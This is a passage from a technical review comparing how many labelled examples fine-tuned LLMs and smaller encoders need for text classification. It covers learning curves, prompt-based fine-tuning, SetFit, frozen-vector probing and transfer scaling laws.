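The training schedule also limited the encoder's performance. Iqbal and colleagues fixed it in advance at 20 passes over the data for samples of up to 500 labels and 5 passes for larger ones, with a minimum of 500 weight updates, so DeBERTa got 640 updates with 500 labels but only 500 with 1,000. Between those sizes, its macro-F1 fell from 54.8 to 51.5 on CLINC150 and from 70.4 to 66.8 on HWU64. With 2,500 labels on CLINC150, its top prediction was correct 82% of the time but had an average probability of only 32%. Such low probabilities for mostly correct predictions probably mean that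 training stopped too early. Even TF-IDF beat DeBERTa on CLINC150 at every size up to 2,500 labels, with 82.0 against 51.5 at 1,000.

Qwen followed the same schedule, but a short schedule harms a model that starts at 93.9 much less than one that starts from 150 random rows.

At every sample size, Iqbal and colleagues also used a full development set of 498 to 2,994 labelled texts to choose the settings and the best point in training. A model "trained on 100 labels" therefore depended on at least 498 more.

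They later reran the experiment to deal with both problems. They trained each model on 80% of its labels, used the other 20% to choose settings and decide when to stop, and allowed up to 2,000 updates. DeBERTa did much better in the middle of the curve. With 1,000 labels it scored 77.4 on CLINC150 and 87.3 on HWU64, up from 51.5 and 66.8. It did worse at the smallest training size, falling from 64.3 to 51.0 on FPB with 100 labels. On CLINC150, all five of its runs with 100 labels did no better than always guessing the most common class.

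In the rerun, DeBERTa's crossover ranges stayed the same, but Qwen's changed on two datasets. Qwen overtook Jev slightly earlier on TREC-6, and on CLINC150 it only drew level with Jev at 2,500 labels. With 500 labels, Qwen was never more than 1.1 points below Jev, so it scored at least 96.7 on CLINC150, still about 19 points above the encoder with 1,000 labels. On HWU64, Qwen with 500 labels led the encoder with 1,000 by at least 2 points, so better training removed most of the gap there.

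Training the encoder differently might close more of the gap. With SetFit and 3 labels per class, the MPNet encoder in Loukas and colleagues scored 76.7 on Banking77, choosing among all 77 classes. DeBERTa scored 54.8 on CLINC150 with 3 or 4 labels per class, choosing among only 18 or 19 classes. The datasets differ, but CLINC150 was the easier one in tests by Rafe and Das. Much of DeBERTa's deficit therefore probably comes from its randomly initialised output layer and its training method, and would shrink if those changed, even with the model's size fixed.

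Limiting the classes a model can choose from affects the comparison with Jev more than the comparison between the trained models. Iqbal and colleagues divided the classes of CLINC150 and HWU64 into fixed groups of 18 to 22 and offered every model only the group that contained the right answer. The other datasets have only 3 or 6 classes, and the models chose among all of them. When Rafe and Das offered all 150 classes of CLINC150, a fully trained DeBERTa beat Jev by 4 points. The shorter lists therefore seem to be why the encoder did not overtake Jev on CLINC150 in the tests by Iqbal and colleagues.

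A real system would first have to pick the group. Iqbal and colleagues used a TF-IDF classifier for this, which picked the wrong group for 6 to 7% of requests. Every model lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy, and their order stayed the same. The researchers didn't train Qwen to choose among all 150 options at once, which would be harder and require a much longer prompt.

### Five hundred labels on 13 tasks

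Šuppa and Kopčan compared a much larger LLM with encoders at a single sample size of 500 labels per task. They used 13 tasks from recent papers, each with a published score. The LLM was Qwen3.8-27B, trained with LoRA to output the token for the correct option. For the encoder, they tried three methods on every task: fine-tuning RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large, SetFit, and regression on frozen embeddings. They kept whichever scored best on validation data, which was ordinary fine-tuning for 12 of the 13 tasks.

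They report how much of the gap training closes between Jev's score without labels and the score of the original paper's method, which usually had the full training set. On EZ-STANCE, for example, a model must decide whether a tweet's author is for, against or neutral towards something. Jev scores 60.7 and the published method 81.2, a gap of 20.5 points. The encoder reaches 69.8, closing 44% of the gap, and the LLM reaches 79.5, closing 92%. Over the 13 tasks, the encoder closes a median of 59% and the LLM 97%.

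The 13 tasks come from 11 test sets, because Šuppa and Kopčan count an essay-scoring dataset three times, once for each quality the essays are marked on. Leaving those three out changes the medians only slightly, to 53% and 96%. The table shows the other ten tasks, scored with each paper's own metric.

| Task (classes) | Labels per class | Jev, no labels | Best encoder | Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | Published method |
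|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2ORC: field of a scientific abstract (19) | 26 | 52.9 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| TB-Dense: order of two events in the news (6) | 83 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 68.9 | 68.6 |
| Implicit Hate: kind of hate speech (6) | 83 | 41.9 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Re3-Sci: purpose of an edit to a paper (5) | 100 | 66.7 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| INLI: whether one sentence implies another (4) | 125 | 76.8 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
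| MATRES: which of two events starts first (4) | 125 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| EZ-STANCE: stance of a tweet (3) | 167 | 60.7 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| HateXplain: hate speech (3) | 167 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Latent Hate: hate speech (3) | 167 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 |
| LifeTox: whether advice is safe (2) | 250 | 78.4 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |

The LLM is significantly ahead of the encoder on nine of these ten tasks, and they tie on INLI. On the essays the two models don't differ significantly, though the encoder scores nearly 7 points higher on one of the three qualities. Over all 13 tasks the LLM's median lead is 5.2 points. This is more useful than the percentages, since 97% of a small gap may be only a few points. The 38-point lead on TB-Dense is weak evidence, because the encoder's training was unstable and its three runs scored from 23 to 42.

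Šuppa and Kopčan picked eight of the 13 tasks because Jev did badly on them and the labels appeared to follow rules that the class names don't state. They chose the other five by a fixed rule, and the medians barely change on those five alone, at 58% and 100%. Class names alone can't explain an LLM's lead on tasks like those eight. The LLM has to learn the annotators' habits from the 500 examples, and it seems to do so better than an encoder does.

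Šuppa and Kopčan also compared a trained Qwen3.8-27B with an untrained one, for which they used the labels to improve the questions they asked and fitted a logistic regression on its answers. The trained version scored higher on all 13 tasks, and significantly higher on eight. The comparison is slightly unfair to the untrained version, because the search for better questions used Jev's answers instead of Qwen's.

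The count of 500 excludes the validation labels, which were used to choose settings for both models. This gave neither model an advantage, but someone with only 500 labels in total would have to hold some back for validation and would probably get lower scores from both. The LLM was trained only once per task because Šuppa and Kopčan cut their planned three runs to one to stay within their computing budget. Its scores could be a little high or low by chance, and nobody knows by how much. The LLM often did best in its last pass over the data, so longer training might have helped.

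The published scores are also only a rough basis for comparison. The LLM reaches or comes within half a point of the published score on six of the 13 tasks, but Šuppa and Kopčan had to rebuild some of the test sets from incomplete releases. On HateXplain and Implicit Hate, for instance, the published score comes from a different selection of posts. This doesn't affect the comparison between the encoder and the LLM, which were evaluated on the same test sets.

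### One family of models at several sizes

The models in these experiments differ in design and pretraining as well as size. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues raised a similar problem in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023). They objected that most comparisons of the two methods used a huge model, such as GPT-3, for in-context learning and a small one, such as RoBERTa-large, for fine-tuning, so any difference in results could come from the method or the model.

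They therefore used seven sizes of one LLM family, OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. They fine-tuned each size on 2 to 128 examples and also tried putting up to 32 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning reused the pretrained output layer, with "Yes" and "No" as label words, so no model started from random class weights. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another in two of the datasets, and whether two questions mean the same thing in the third.

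With 16 examples, fine-tuning and in-context learning gave similar accuracy for models of equal size. On the two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, both methods improved as the models grew. Mosbach and colleagues also tested the models on sentences designed to mislead a classifier that relies on shared words. After fine-tuning on 16 examples from one of the two datasets, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored about 3 percentage points higher on these sentences than the 125-million-parameter model. The gain over the 125-million model was about 12 points for the 6.7-billion model, 14 for the 13-billion model and 9 for the 30-billion model.

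On the third dataset size made no clear difference. Only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better there than always giving the commoner answer.

This is the cleanest evidence in this section that a larger model can learn more from the same few labels, because the models share the same family, pretraining text and output layer. However, all the tasks have two classes, so 16 examples means 8 per class. The results don't show whether the jump would come at the same size with 20 classes, or at all.

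### How the lead changes as labels are added

The five datasets in Iqbal and colleagues look much more alike when arranged by labels per class than by total labels. With fewer than 4 labels per class, the LLM leads the encoder by 42 to 74 points. The lead is 10 to 22 points with 8 to 17 labels per class, 5 to 19 points with 33 to 83, and about 3 points or less from 167 upwards. At the same number of labels per class, the lead is fairly similar even for datasets with very different numbers of classes. With 17 labels per class, it is 10 points on TREC-6 and 18 on CLINC150. Having many classes may hurt the encoder mainly because it leaves fewer labels for each class.

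These figures come from the original schedule, which undertrained DeBERTa on HWU64 and CLINC150, so the true decline is probably less steep.

A lead in points also shrinks because both models approach the maximum score. On TREC-6, for example, both score about 97 with 2,500 labels. It therefore helps to compare how many labels each model needs to reach the same score. On FPB, the encoder needed about 1,000 labels to match the LLM's score with 100. On CLINC150, it needed more than 5,000 to match the LLM's score with 500. On HateXplain, it needed about 200 to match the LLM's score with 100. The encoder thus needed from two to more than ten times as many labels as the LLM, and the difference was smallest on HateXplain, where the LLM was weakest before training.

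In their three tasks with 167 labels per class, Šuppa and Kopčan found that the LLM led by 5 to 10 points, whereas Iqbal and colleagues found leads of 1 to 3 points. Both teams tested HateXplain with 500 labels, where Šuppa and Kopčan's 27-billion-parameter LLM led by 5.6 points and Iqbal and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter LLM led by 1.2. The larger LLM may have learned more from each label, but the evidence is weak because the teams used different selections of posts, prompts and training settings.

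The larger model does not always perform better, as Pecher and colleagues showed with fine-tuned LLMs. In *Train After You Measure* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on one person's e-mails did worse than a TF-IDF classifier at judging urgency and the need for action, no matter how many labels it was trained on.

Nobody appears to have trained one family of models at many sizes on tasks with many classes while holding the number of labels per class fixed. Nobody has followed a model as large as Qwen3.8-27B along a whole learning curve, so it isn't clear whether encoders would catch up with it at 2,500 labels, as DeBERTa did with Qwen3.5-4B on HateXplain. Both of the large 2026 comparisons also gave the class names to the LLM but not to the fine-tuned encoder, which had to learn the classes from examples. An encoder of the same size that was also given the names might need far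 fewer labels.

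## Controlled tests of model size, prompts and pretraining

When an LLM beats an encoder trained on the same labels, as Qwen beat DeBERTa, size is only one possible reason. The LLM also reads text in one direction, was pretrained on different text and was given the class names. Each experiment below changes only one of these factors, or nearly so. The effect of class names is the easiest to measure, because researchers can fine-tune the same encoder with and without them. With about 16 labels per class, including the names in a prompt helps a great deal with ratings and inference but very little with topics. There is much less evidence on the effect of size alone.

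### One encoder, with and without a prompt

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) introduced prompt-based fine-tuning with patterns and verbalizers. It uses restaurant reviews to show why a few examples may not be enough. Suppose a review praising a pizza has one label, and a review saying that better sushi costs half as much has another. The labels might separate pizza from sushi, or reviews that mention price from those that don't. These two examples don't show how to label a complaint about an overpriced pizza, but a one-sentence description of the task would.

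Pattern-exploiting training (PET) first fine-tunes a separate copy of RoBERTa-large for each of several patterns. It then uses all the copies together to estimate class probabilities for a large set of unlabelled texts. Finally, it trains an ordinary classifier with a new head on those probabilities.

The first number in the table is for RoBERTa-large given a new head and trained directly on the labels, and the second is for PET. The scores are accuracy in percent, with labels per class in brackets. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

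| Task (classes) | 10 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic (4) | 25.0 / 87.5 (2.5) | 82.1 / 86.3 (12.5) | 86.0 / 88.3 (25) | 86.9 / 86.9 (250) |
| Yahoo, topic (10) | 10.1 / 63.8 (1) | 52.5 / 66.2 (5) | 62.9 / 69.2 (10) | 70.5 / 72.7 (100) |
| Yelp, star rating (5) | 21.1 / 52.9 (2) | 44.8 / 60.0 (10) | 53.0 / 61.9 (20) | 63.0 / 64.8 (200) |
| MNLI, inference (3) | 34.2 / 41.8 (3) | 45.6 / 63.9 (17) | 47.9 / 74.7 (33) | 73.1 / 85.3 (333) |

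With 10 labels, the model with a new head does no better than chance on any of the four tasks. PET scores 87.5 on AG News, and most of that comes from pretraining, since RoBERTa-large scores 79.4 with the best pattern before any fine-tuning. The two methods score the same on AG News with 1,000 labels, but on MNLI, PET with 100 labels beats a new head with 1,000.

PET also uses unlabelled text and several copies of the model, so its results may not be due to the prompt alone. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* presents LM-BFF, a method that uses neither. It trains a single RoBERTa-large on 16 labels per class and uses another 16 per class to choose the settings. On SNLI, a three-class inference task similar to MNLI, it scored 77.2% with 48 training labels, while training with a new head instead of a prompt scored 48.4%.

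The same work varied the label words while keeping the pattern. On film reviews with two classes, "great" and "terrible" gave 92.7%, compared with 81.4% for a new head. Using "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative gave 91.5%. Swapping "great" and "terrible" still gave 83.2%, though scores varied widely between samples. On SNLI, assigning "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" to the wrong classes lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 60.6%, still 12 points above a new head. The meaning of the label words therefore explains only part of the benefit of a prompt.

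### What a prompt is worth in labels

Le Scao and Rush turned this benefit into a number of labels. They trained RoBERTa-large with a new head and with a prompt on samples from 10 labels up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size. This gave two learning curves per task. For any score that both curves reach, they could read off how many more labels the new head needed. They then averaged this difference over all the scores that the two curves share:

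$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{s_2 - s_1}\int_{s_1}^{s_2} \left( n_{\text{head}}(s) - n_{\text{prompt}}(s) \right) ds$$

Here *n*(*s*) is the number of labels needed to reach the score *s*, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the lowest and highest shared scores. On a graph, this is the area between the curves divided by its height.

For example, suppose a model with a new head needs 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 labels to reach accuracies of 60, 70 and 80%, and the same model with a prompt needs 200, 1,000 and 5,000. The prompt then saves 800 labels at 60%, 2,000 at 70% and 5,000 at 80%. If we draw straight lines between these points, the saving averages 1,400 labels between 60 and 70% and 3,500 between 70 and 80%, or 2,450 overall. Learning curves flatten as they rise, so the average mostly reflects the savings at high accuracy. Somebody with only 200 labels would save 800.

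On MNLI, the prompt was worth 3,506 labels, plus or minus 536, or about 1,170 per class. This is an average over a dataset of nearly 393,000 labels, so a model with a prompt and 10 labels does not necessarily match one with a new classification head and 3,516 labels.

Le Scao and Rush also replaced the label words with random first names unrelated to the classes. The next table shows, in total labels, how much of a prompt's advantage disappears with this change and how much remains.

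| Task (classes) | Prompt over new head | Lost when first names replace the label words | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, inference (3) | 3,506 | 150 | 3,355 |
| CB, inference (3) | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions (2) | 752 | 299 | 453 |
| RTE, inference (2) | 282 | 404 | −122 |
| WiC, whether a word keeps its meaning (2) | −424 | −354 | −70 |

CB has only 250 labelled examples, and almost all of its saving comes from meaningful label words. On MNLI, meaningful label words save 150 labels, which is less than the uncertainty of 252. Le Scao and Rush suggest that with more data, the model learns what arbitrary label words stand for but still benefits from the pattern. The large saving on MNLI therefore comes mostly from presenting the task as a sentence with a blank and reusing the pretrained output layer. CB is probably the better guide for somebody with a few dozen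 labels.

On WiC, the prompt made matters worse. The choice among several sensible prompts usually mattered less than the random variation between runs.

### Which tasks benefit from a prompt

Uddin, Farazi and colleagues tested a larger set of tasks in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (November 2026). They also used RoBERTa-large, and fine-tuned it in two ways on the same samples, with a new head and with a prompt. The table gives average accuracy on 11 datasets, eight of them binary.

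| Training labels | New head | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.82 | 91.91 |
| 128 | 90.69 | 92.84 |
| 512 | 93.22 | 93.85 |
| 2,048 (10 datasets) | 93.95 | 94.29 |
| 8,192 | 94.65 | 95.08 |

With 64 labels, the binary tasks have 32 per class and the other three have 11 to 16. Linear interpolation between the scores for 128 and 512 labels suggests that a new head needs about 310 labels to match a prompt with 64, so the prompt would reduce the number of labels needed about fivefold. This is within the range of reductions found for Qwen compared with DeBERTa, but here both models have the same size and pretraining.

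These low-label scores depend on many more labels than the table shows. Uddin and colleagues chose the learning rate and the best point in training using a development set of 1,024 labelled texts (245 for one dataset). Both methods used this set, so the comparison is fair, but somebody with only 64 labels couldn't expect to reach 91.91%.

Uddin and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, with 16 labels per class for training and another 16 for development. On the first 11 datasets, the new head averaged 84.71% and the prompt 90.50%, a wider gap than before. On six other datasets, most of them multiclass, the averages were 61.44% and 65.20%. The second comparison is cleaner because an LLM had written the prompts for the first 11 datasets, and they had it revise some of those prompts after seeing test results.

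The averages hide a large difference between kinds of task, which is clear from the eight multiclass datasets.

| Task (classes) | Training labels in total, 16 per class | New head | Prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic (4) | 64 | 87.4 | 88.6 | +1.2 |
| BBC News, topic (5) | 80 | 96.3 | 96.9 | +0.6 |
| TREC, question type (6) | 96 | 82.5 | 84.5 | +2.0 |
| Yahoo, topic (10) | 160 | 66.0 | 69.7 | +3.7 |
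| DBpedia, kind of thing (14) | 224 | 97.9 | 98.2 | +0.4 |
| SST-5, film rating (5) | 80 | 39.4 | 48.4 | +9.1 |
| Yelp, star rating (5) | 80 | 50.9 | 59.2 | +8.2 |
| Amazon, star rating (5) | 80 | 44.6 | 57.9 | +13.3 |

The prompt adds 1.6 points on average for topics and question types and 10.2 for ratings. RoBERTa probably needs few examples to learn which vocabulary goes with sport or business, so the words "sport" and "business" help little. Ratings depend on a judgement that is hard to learn from a few dozen reviews, and the words "terrible" and "great" help by connecting the classes to what the model learned in pretraining.

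Class names in a prompt can't explain all of an LLM's lead on topic-like tasks. Qwen led DeBERTa by 10 points on TREC with 17 labels per class, while a prompt raised RoBERTa-large's score by only 2 points with 16. However, the two experiments used different encoders and settings. LoRA alone raised RoBERTa-large's score on TREC by 3.6 points, so some of Qwen's lead could come from how DeBERTa was trained.

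A prompt can also lower accuracy. On CoLA, where the model must decide whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy was 57.8% with the prompt and 69.9% with a new head. Always choosing the more common class would give 69.1%.

### Training an encoder on pairs

An encoder can learn from few labels without using class names. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduced SetFit, the method with which MPNet beat GPT-4 on bank customers' questions with 5 labels per class. Suppose the library has 8 labelled abstracts from each of its seven fields, 56 in all. They form 56 × 55 / 2 = 1,540 possible pairs, of which 196 pair abstracts from the same field and 1,344 pair abstracts from different fields.

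SetFit uses only a sample of these. For each field, it draws 20 pairs of abstracts from that field and 20 pairs that combine it with another field, for a total of 280 pairs for the library. The encoder turns both abstracts in a pair into vectors. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights so that the vectors' cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, moves towards 1 for the same field and towards 0 for different fields. Finally, SetFit fits a logistic regression to the 56 new vectors to predict which of the seven fields an abstract belongs to.

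Pairing adds no information to the 56 labels, but it groups the abstracts by field before the output layer has to separate them.

Tunstall and colleagues compared SetFit, using a 110-million-parameter MPNet encoder, with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a larger model. Over five datasets with 2 to 6 classes, SetFit averaged 62.3 and RoBERTa-large 43.0 with 8 labels per class. With 64 per class, they averaged 75.3 and 69.7. By linear interpolation between its two scores, RoBERTa-large would need roughly 50 labels per class to match the 62.3 that SetFit reached with 8, about six times as many. Some of this saving may come from the encoder's earlier training rather than SetFit's training on sentence pairs, because this MPNet had already learned to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

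Tunstall and colleagues also compared SetFit with a much larger model, the LLM T0 fine-tuned with a method called T-Few. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced T-Few in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. It learns small vectors that rescale the values inside the model. T-Few comes in versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Tunstall and colleagues lacked the hardware to run the larger one, so their learning-curve comparison uses the 3-billion version, which averaged 63.4 with 8 labels per class and 70.3 with 64.

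SetFit seems to match T-Few, a model 27 times its size, with 8 labels per class and to beat it by 5 points with 64, largely because of one binary dataset in which the model must find statements about things that didn't happen. With 8 labels per class, SetFit scored 40.3 on that dataset and T-Few scored 19.0. On the other four datasets, T-Few leads by an average of 6.7 points with 8 labels per class and 0.6 with 64. This looks much more like the usual pattern, in which the larger model's lead shrinks as labels are added.

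On RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 labelled examples per task, the 11-billion-parameter version of T-Few scored 75.8. SetFit scored 71.3 with a version of RoBERTa-large and 66.9 with the smaller MPNet. GPT-3, by far the largest of these models, scored 62.7. Scores on RAFT therefore don't consistently rise with model size. T-Few's lead over SetFit could also be due to its base model, T0, which had already been trained on many other tasks written as prompts.

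### Frozen vectors from larger models

Another way to compare models is to fit logistic regressions to vectors from the frozen models. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, did this for 17 tasks with 2 to 4 classes. They put each text into a prompt that ends with a question about its class, and used the LLM's final vector just before it would answer as the regression's input. With 100 labels in total, each class had 25 to 50 on average, depending on the number of classes.

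The table groups their accuracy scores by number of classes. BGE-large is an encoder trained to produce sentence embeddings, and the other three models are LLMs.

| Source of the vectors | Parameters | 10 binary tasks | 7 tasks with 3 or 4 classes | All 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 326 million | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Zephyr | 3 billion | 83% | 73% | 79% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 84% | 73% | 80% |
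| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 83% | 74% | 79% |

The LLMs beat the encoder by about 9 points on tasks with 3 or 4 classes and by about 4 points on binary tasks. Among the LLMs, size makes no visible difference. Before training, the larger Llama 2 answered the questions better than the smaller one (66% against 62%), but that advantage disappeared after training on 100 labels.

Vectors from the 7-billion-parameter model beat the late-2023 version of GPT-4, used without task-specific training, on 13 of the 17 tasks. For most tasks, 60 to 75 labels per class were enough, but some of the 13 took more than 100 labels.

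Part of the gap between the encoder and the LLMs comes from the prompt. When Buckmann and Hill gave Llama 2 the text without the question, its vectors became less useful on most tasks. On a three-class task about attitudes to abortion, the number of labels needed to beat GPT-4 rose from 20 to 83 per class. On financial news, the classifier no longer beat GPT-4 at any size they tried. The question seems to concentrate the relevant information, as ten directions accounted for a median of 63% of the variation between vectors with the question and 39% without it.

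Adding the question to BGE-large's input didn't help and often lowered its accuracy, but other encoders can benefit. In experiments by Uddin and colleagues, logistic regression on frozen RoBERTa-large vectors with 64 labels averaged 77.3% when the encoder read the plain text, and 86.5% when the text was in a prompt with a blank and the classifier used the vector at the blank. BGE-large is therefore a poor proxy for small models in general, and the 9-point gap can't be attributed to size.

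Uddin and colleagues ran each text through the frozen encoder once as plain text and once in each of 16 prompts, then chose among 113 simple classifiers that used the outputs. With 64 labels, this method averaged 91.3%, almost as high as training all the weights through a prompt (91.9%). However, they chose the classifiers using the same large development set, and earlier test results had influenced the method. With 16 labels per class on the six cleaner datasets, the method averaged 63.8%, between fine-tuning with a new head (61.4%) and prompt-based fine-tuning (65.2%). So a model of RoBERTa's size already contains much of the information these tasks need, but ordinary fine-tuning with a new head doesn't use all of it when there are few labels.

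### Reading direction and pretraining

Encoders and LLMs usually differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of reading direction. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Seq vs Seq* by building pairs of models from scratch. Their Ettin models come in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. At each size, an encoder and a decoder have the same layers and learned from the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in reading direction and in what they learn to predict.

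On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2%, and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. Weller and colleagues also report that the encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion, even after they trained that decoder further to predict hidden tokens, as an encoder does. For classification, then, reading in both directions from the start helped more than doubling the number of parameters did.

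All these scores come from fine-tuning on the full MNLI training set, which has about 131,000 labels per class, so they don't show which design learns more from 10 or 50 labels per class. Still, they make it less likely that left-to-right processing is the reason LLMs need fewer labels. If the encoder's advantage also holds with few labels, some other feature of LLMs must more than offset it.

The pretraining text is one possible factor. In *HTLM*, Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021) further trained BART-large, a model with about 400 million parameters, on 23 terabytes of simplified web pages with their HTML markup. Markup often contains titles and category names, so the pages resemble labelled examples. The researchers repeated the measurement by Le Scao and Rush. On MNLI, a prompt was worth 4,020 labels for BART-large and 6,025 for HTLM, the model with the extra training. Meaningful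 label words accounted for 200 of those labels for BART-large and 692 for HTLM.

Model size stayed fixed here, so pretraining alone can change how much a model gains from a prompt, although the test isn't perfectly controlled because HTLM's prompts were also written in HTML. The measure compares each model with itself, so it shows that HTLM gained more from a prompt than BART-large did, but not how many labels either needed to reach a given score. Some figures also look unreliable. For example, HTLM's prompt was supposedly worth 255 labels on CB, which has only 250.

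RoBERTa is an old standard, and *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, October 2026) introduced stronger encoders. Park, Lee and Kang found that hiding fewer tokens during pretraining made encoders better at classification, while hiding more made them better at search. UltraBERT is therefore trained on a mixture of texts with 5% and 50% of the tokens hidden, and on the texts with 5% hidden it also learns to match the predictions of a larger encoder. The next table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of mostly binary language tasks.

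| Encoder | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 86.4 (125 million) | 88.9 (355 million) |
| ModernBERT | 88.4 (149 million) | 90.4 (395 million) |
| Ettin encoder | 88.9 (149 million) | 90.8 (395 million) |
| UltraBERT | 89.5 (152 million) | 91.0 (380 million) |

The smaller UltraBERT beats RoBERTa-large with less than half the parameters. Comparisons that use RoBERTa as the small model may therefore exaggerate the effect of model size. These scores again come from full training sets, so we can't tell from them how many labels UltraBERT would save. The table also leaves out DeBERTa-v3-large, the encoder used in the most detailed recent learning curves.

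More pretraining won't necessarily help encoders catch up with LLMs. Park and colleagues trained encoders on 8.8 trillion tokens and found that their scores after fine-tuning stopped improving at 1 to 2 trillion. On multiple-choice questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder kept improving with more text, while a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder levelled off. This suggests that LLMs benefit from very long pretraining in a way that encoders don't, though the decoder was another team's existing model, trained on different data.

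### Several sizes of one family

The Ettin encoders allow a nearly controlled test of model size, since they share their pretraining text and differ mainly in size. Their scores on MNLI with all its labels are below.

| Parameters | 17 million | 32 million | 68 million | 150 million | 400 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% | 91.8% |

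Increasing model size from 17 million to 400 million parameters adds nearly 12 points, and increasing it further to 1 billion adds another half a point. Park and colleagues found a steadier rise on GLUE. Their encoders with 150 million, 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters, all trained the same way with 15% of tokens hidden, scored 88.9, 90.2 and 91.8. Larger encoders therefore do better even when labels are plentiful, so part of an LLM's lead in accuracy may be unrelated to learning from few examples.

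With few labels, the two available comparisons within a model family differ on whether larger models do better. Mosbach and colleagues found that larger OPT models did better when fine-tuned on 8 labels per class, but with hardly any gain beyond 6.7 billion parameters. Buckmann and Hill found that Llama 2 did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Size may help up to several billion parameters and then stop mattering on simple tasks, which would explain both results.

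Another possible explanation is that Mosbach and colleagues changed the models' weights, while Buckmann and Hill only fitted a classifier to frozen vectors. A larger model might adapt better to a task even if its initial vectors are no better. Testing this would require fine-tuning the Llama models, along with smaller models from the same family, on the same 100 labels.

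## Theories of why a larger model may need fewer labels

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a larger pretrained model may need fewer labels. One might expect it to need more, because a model with more weights can fit the same few examples in more ways, many of which fail on new texts. However, pretraining may take the place of labelled examples, and do so more effectively in a larger model. A larger model may also need a simpler adjustment to do a new task, its vectors may separate the classes better, or it may recognise the task from pretraining.

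Only one of these theories, the one that treats pretraining as extra data, includes model size in its formula. The other three each describe a property that would reduce the need for labels, so they explain why a larger model would need fewer only if larger models have more of that property.

### Pretraining as extra training data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much training data pretraining can replace. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, and others had already learned to predict ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from random weights, to predict code equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, here *T*:

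$$T = k\,F^{\alpha} N^{\beta}$$

*F* is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. For transfer from text to Python, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives *T* ≈ 142 million characters, about 470 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a value of about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data from the measured curve, about twice the formula's result.

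A model ten times larger gets 10^0.38 ≈ 2.4 times as much transferred data, or about 342 million characters. Because α is only 0.18, the small model would need 10^(0.38/0.18) ≈ 130 times as much Python fine-tuning data to raise *T* by the same factor. The added Python also counts as data itself, so in this example the small model needs only about 85 times as much to catch up. Hernandez and colleagues give a round figure of 100.

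Comparing two sizes in this way requires a further assumption, because *T* always refers to a model of the same size trained from scratch. With little Python data, models trained from scratch reached about the same loss whatever their size, because data limited them before capacity did. In that range, equal effective data means roughly equal loss. If capacity does limit the small model, the larger one gains even more.

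The factor of 85 also depends as much on how useful extra fine-tuning data is as on model size. Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on half text and half code in other programming languages. The exponent for model size stayed at 0.38, so a model ten times larger still got 2.4 times the transferred data. But α fell to 0.096, which means extra Python helped less, and by the same calculation the small model would now need nearly 900 times as much of it to catch up. Both factors are rough, because the formula fits only when the fine-tuning data is at most a tenth of what the model could make good use of.

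The law is hard to apply to labels per class, mainly because it describes loss on code, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. The experiment has no classes, labels or accuracy. Every token of Python gives the model something to predict, while a labelled abstract gives it one field out of seven. Nobody can convert "100 times as much Python" into labels per class, and Hernandez and colleagues say they don't know whether the law holds for supervised training. They also took their training settings from work on ordinary text, and on the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned rise.

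They extrapolated to few-shot learning but called the result speculative. For a model the size of GPT-3, they estimated that 300 characters of examples would multiply the effective data by 2.8. To get this figure, they went beyond their measurements by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data, and treated examples in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning data.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula to a single model with 2.8 billion parameters:

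$$L = (A\,p^{-a} + G)\,f^{-b} + E$$

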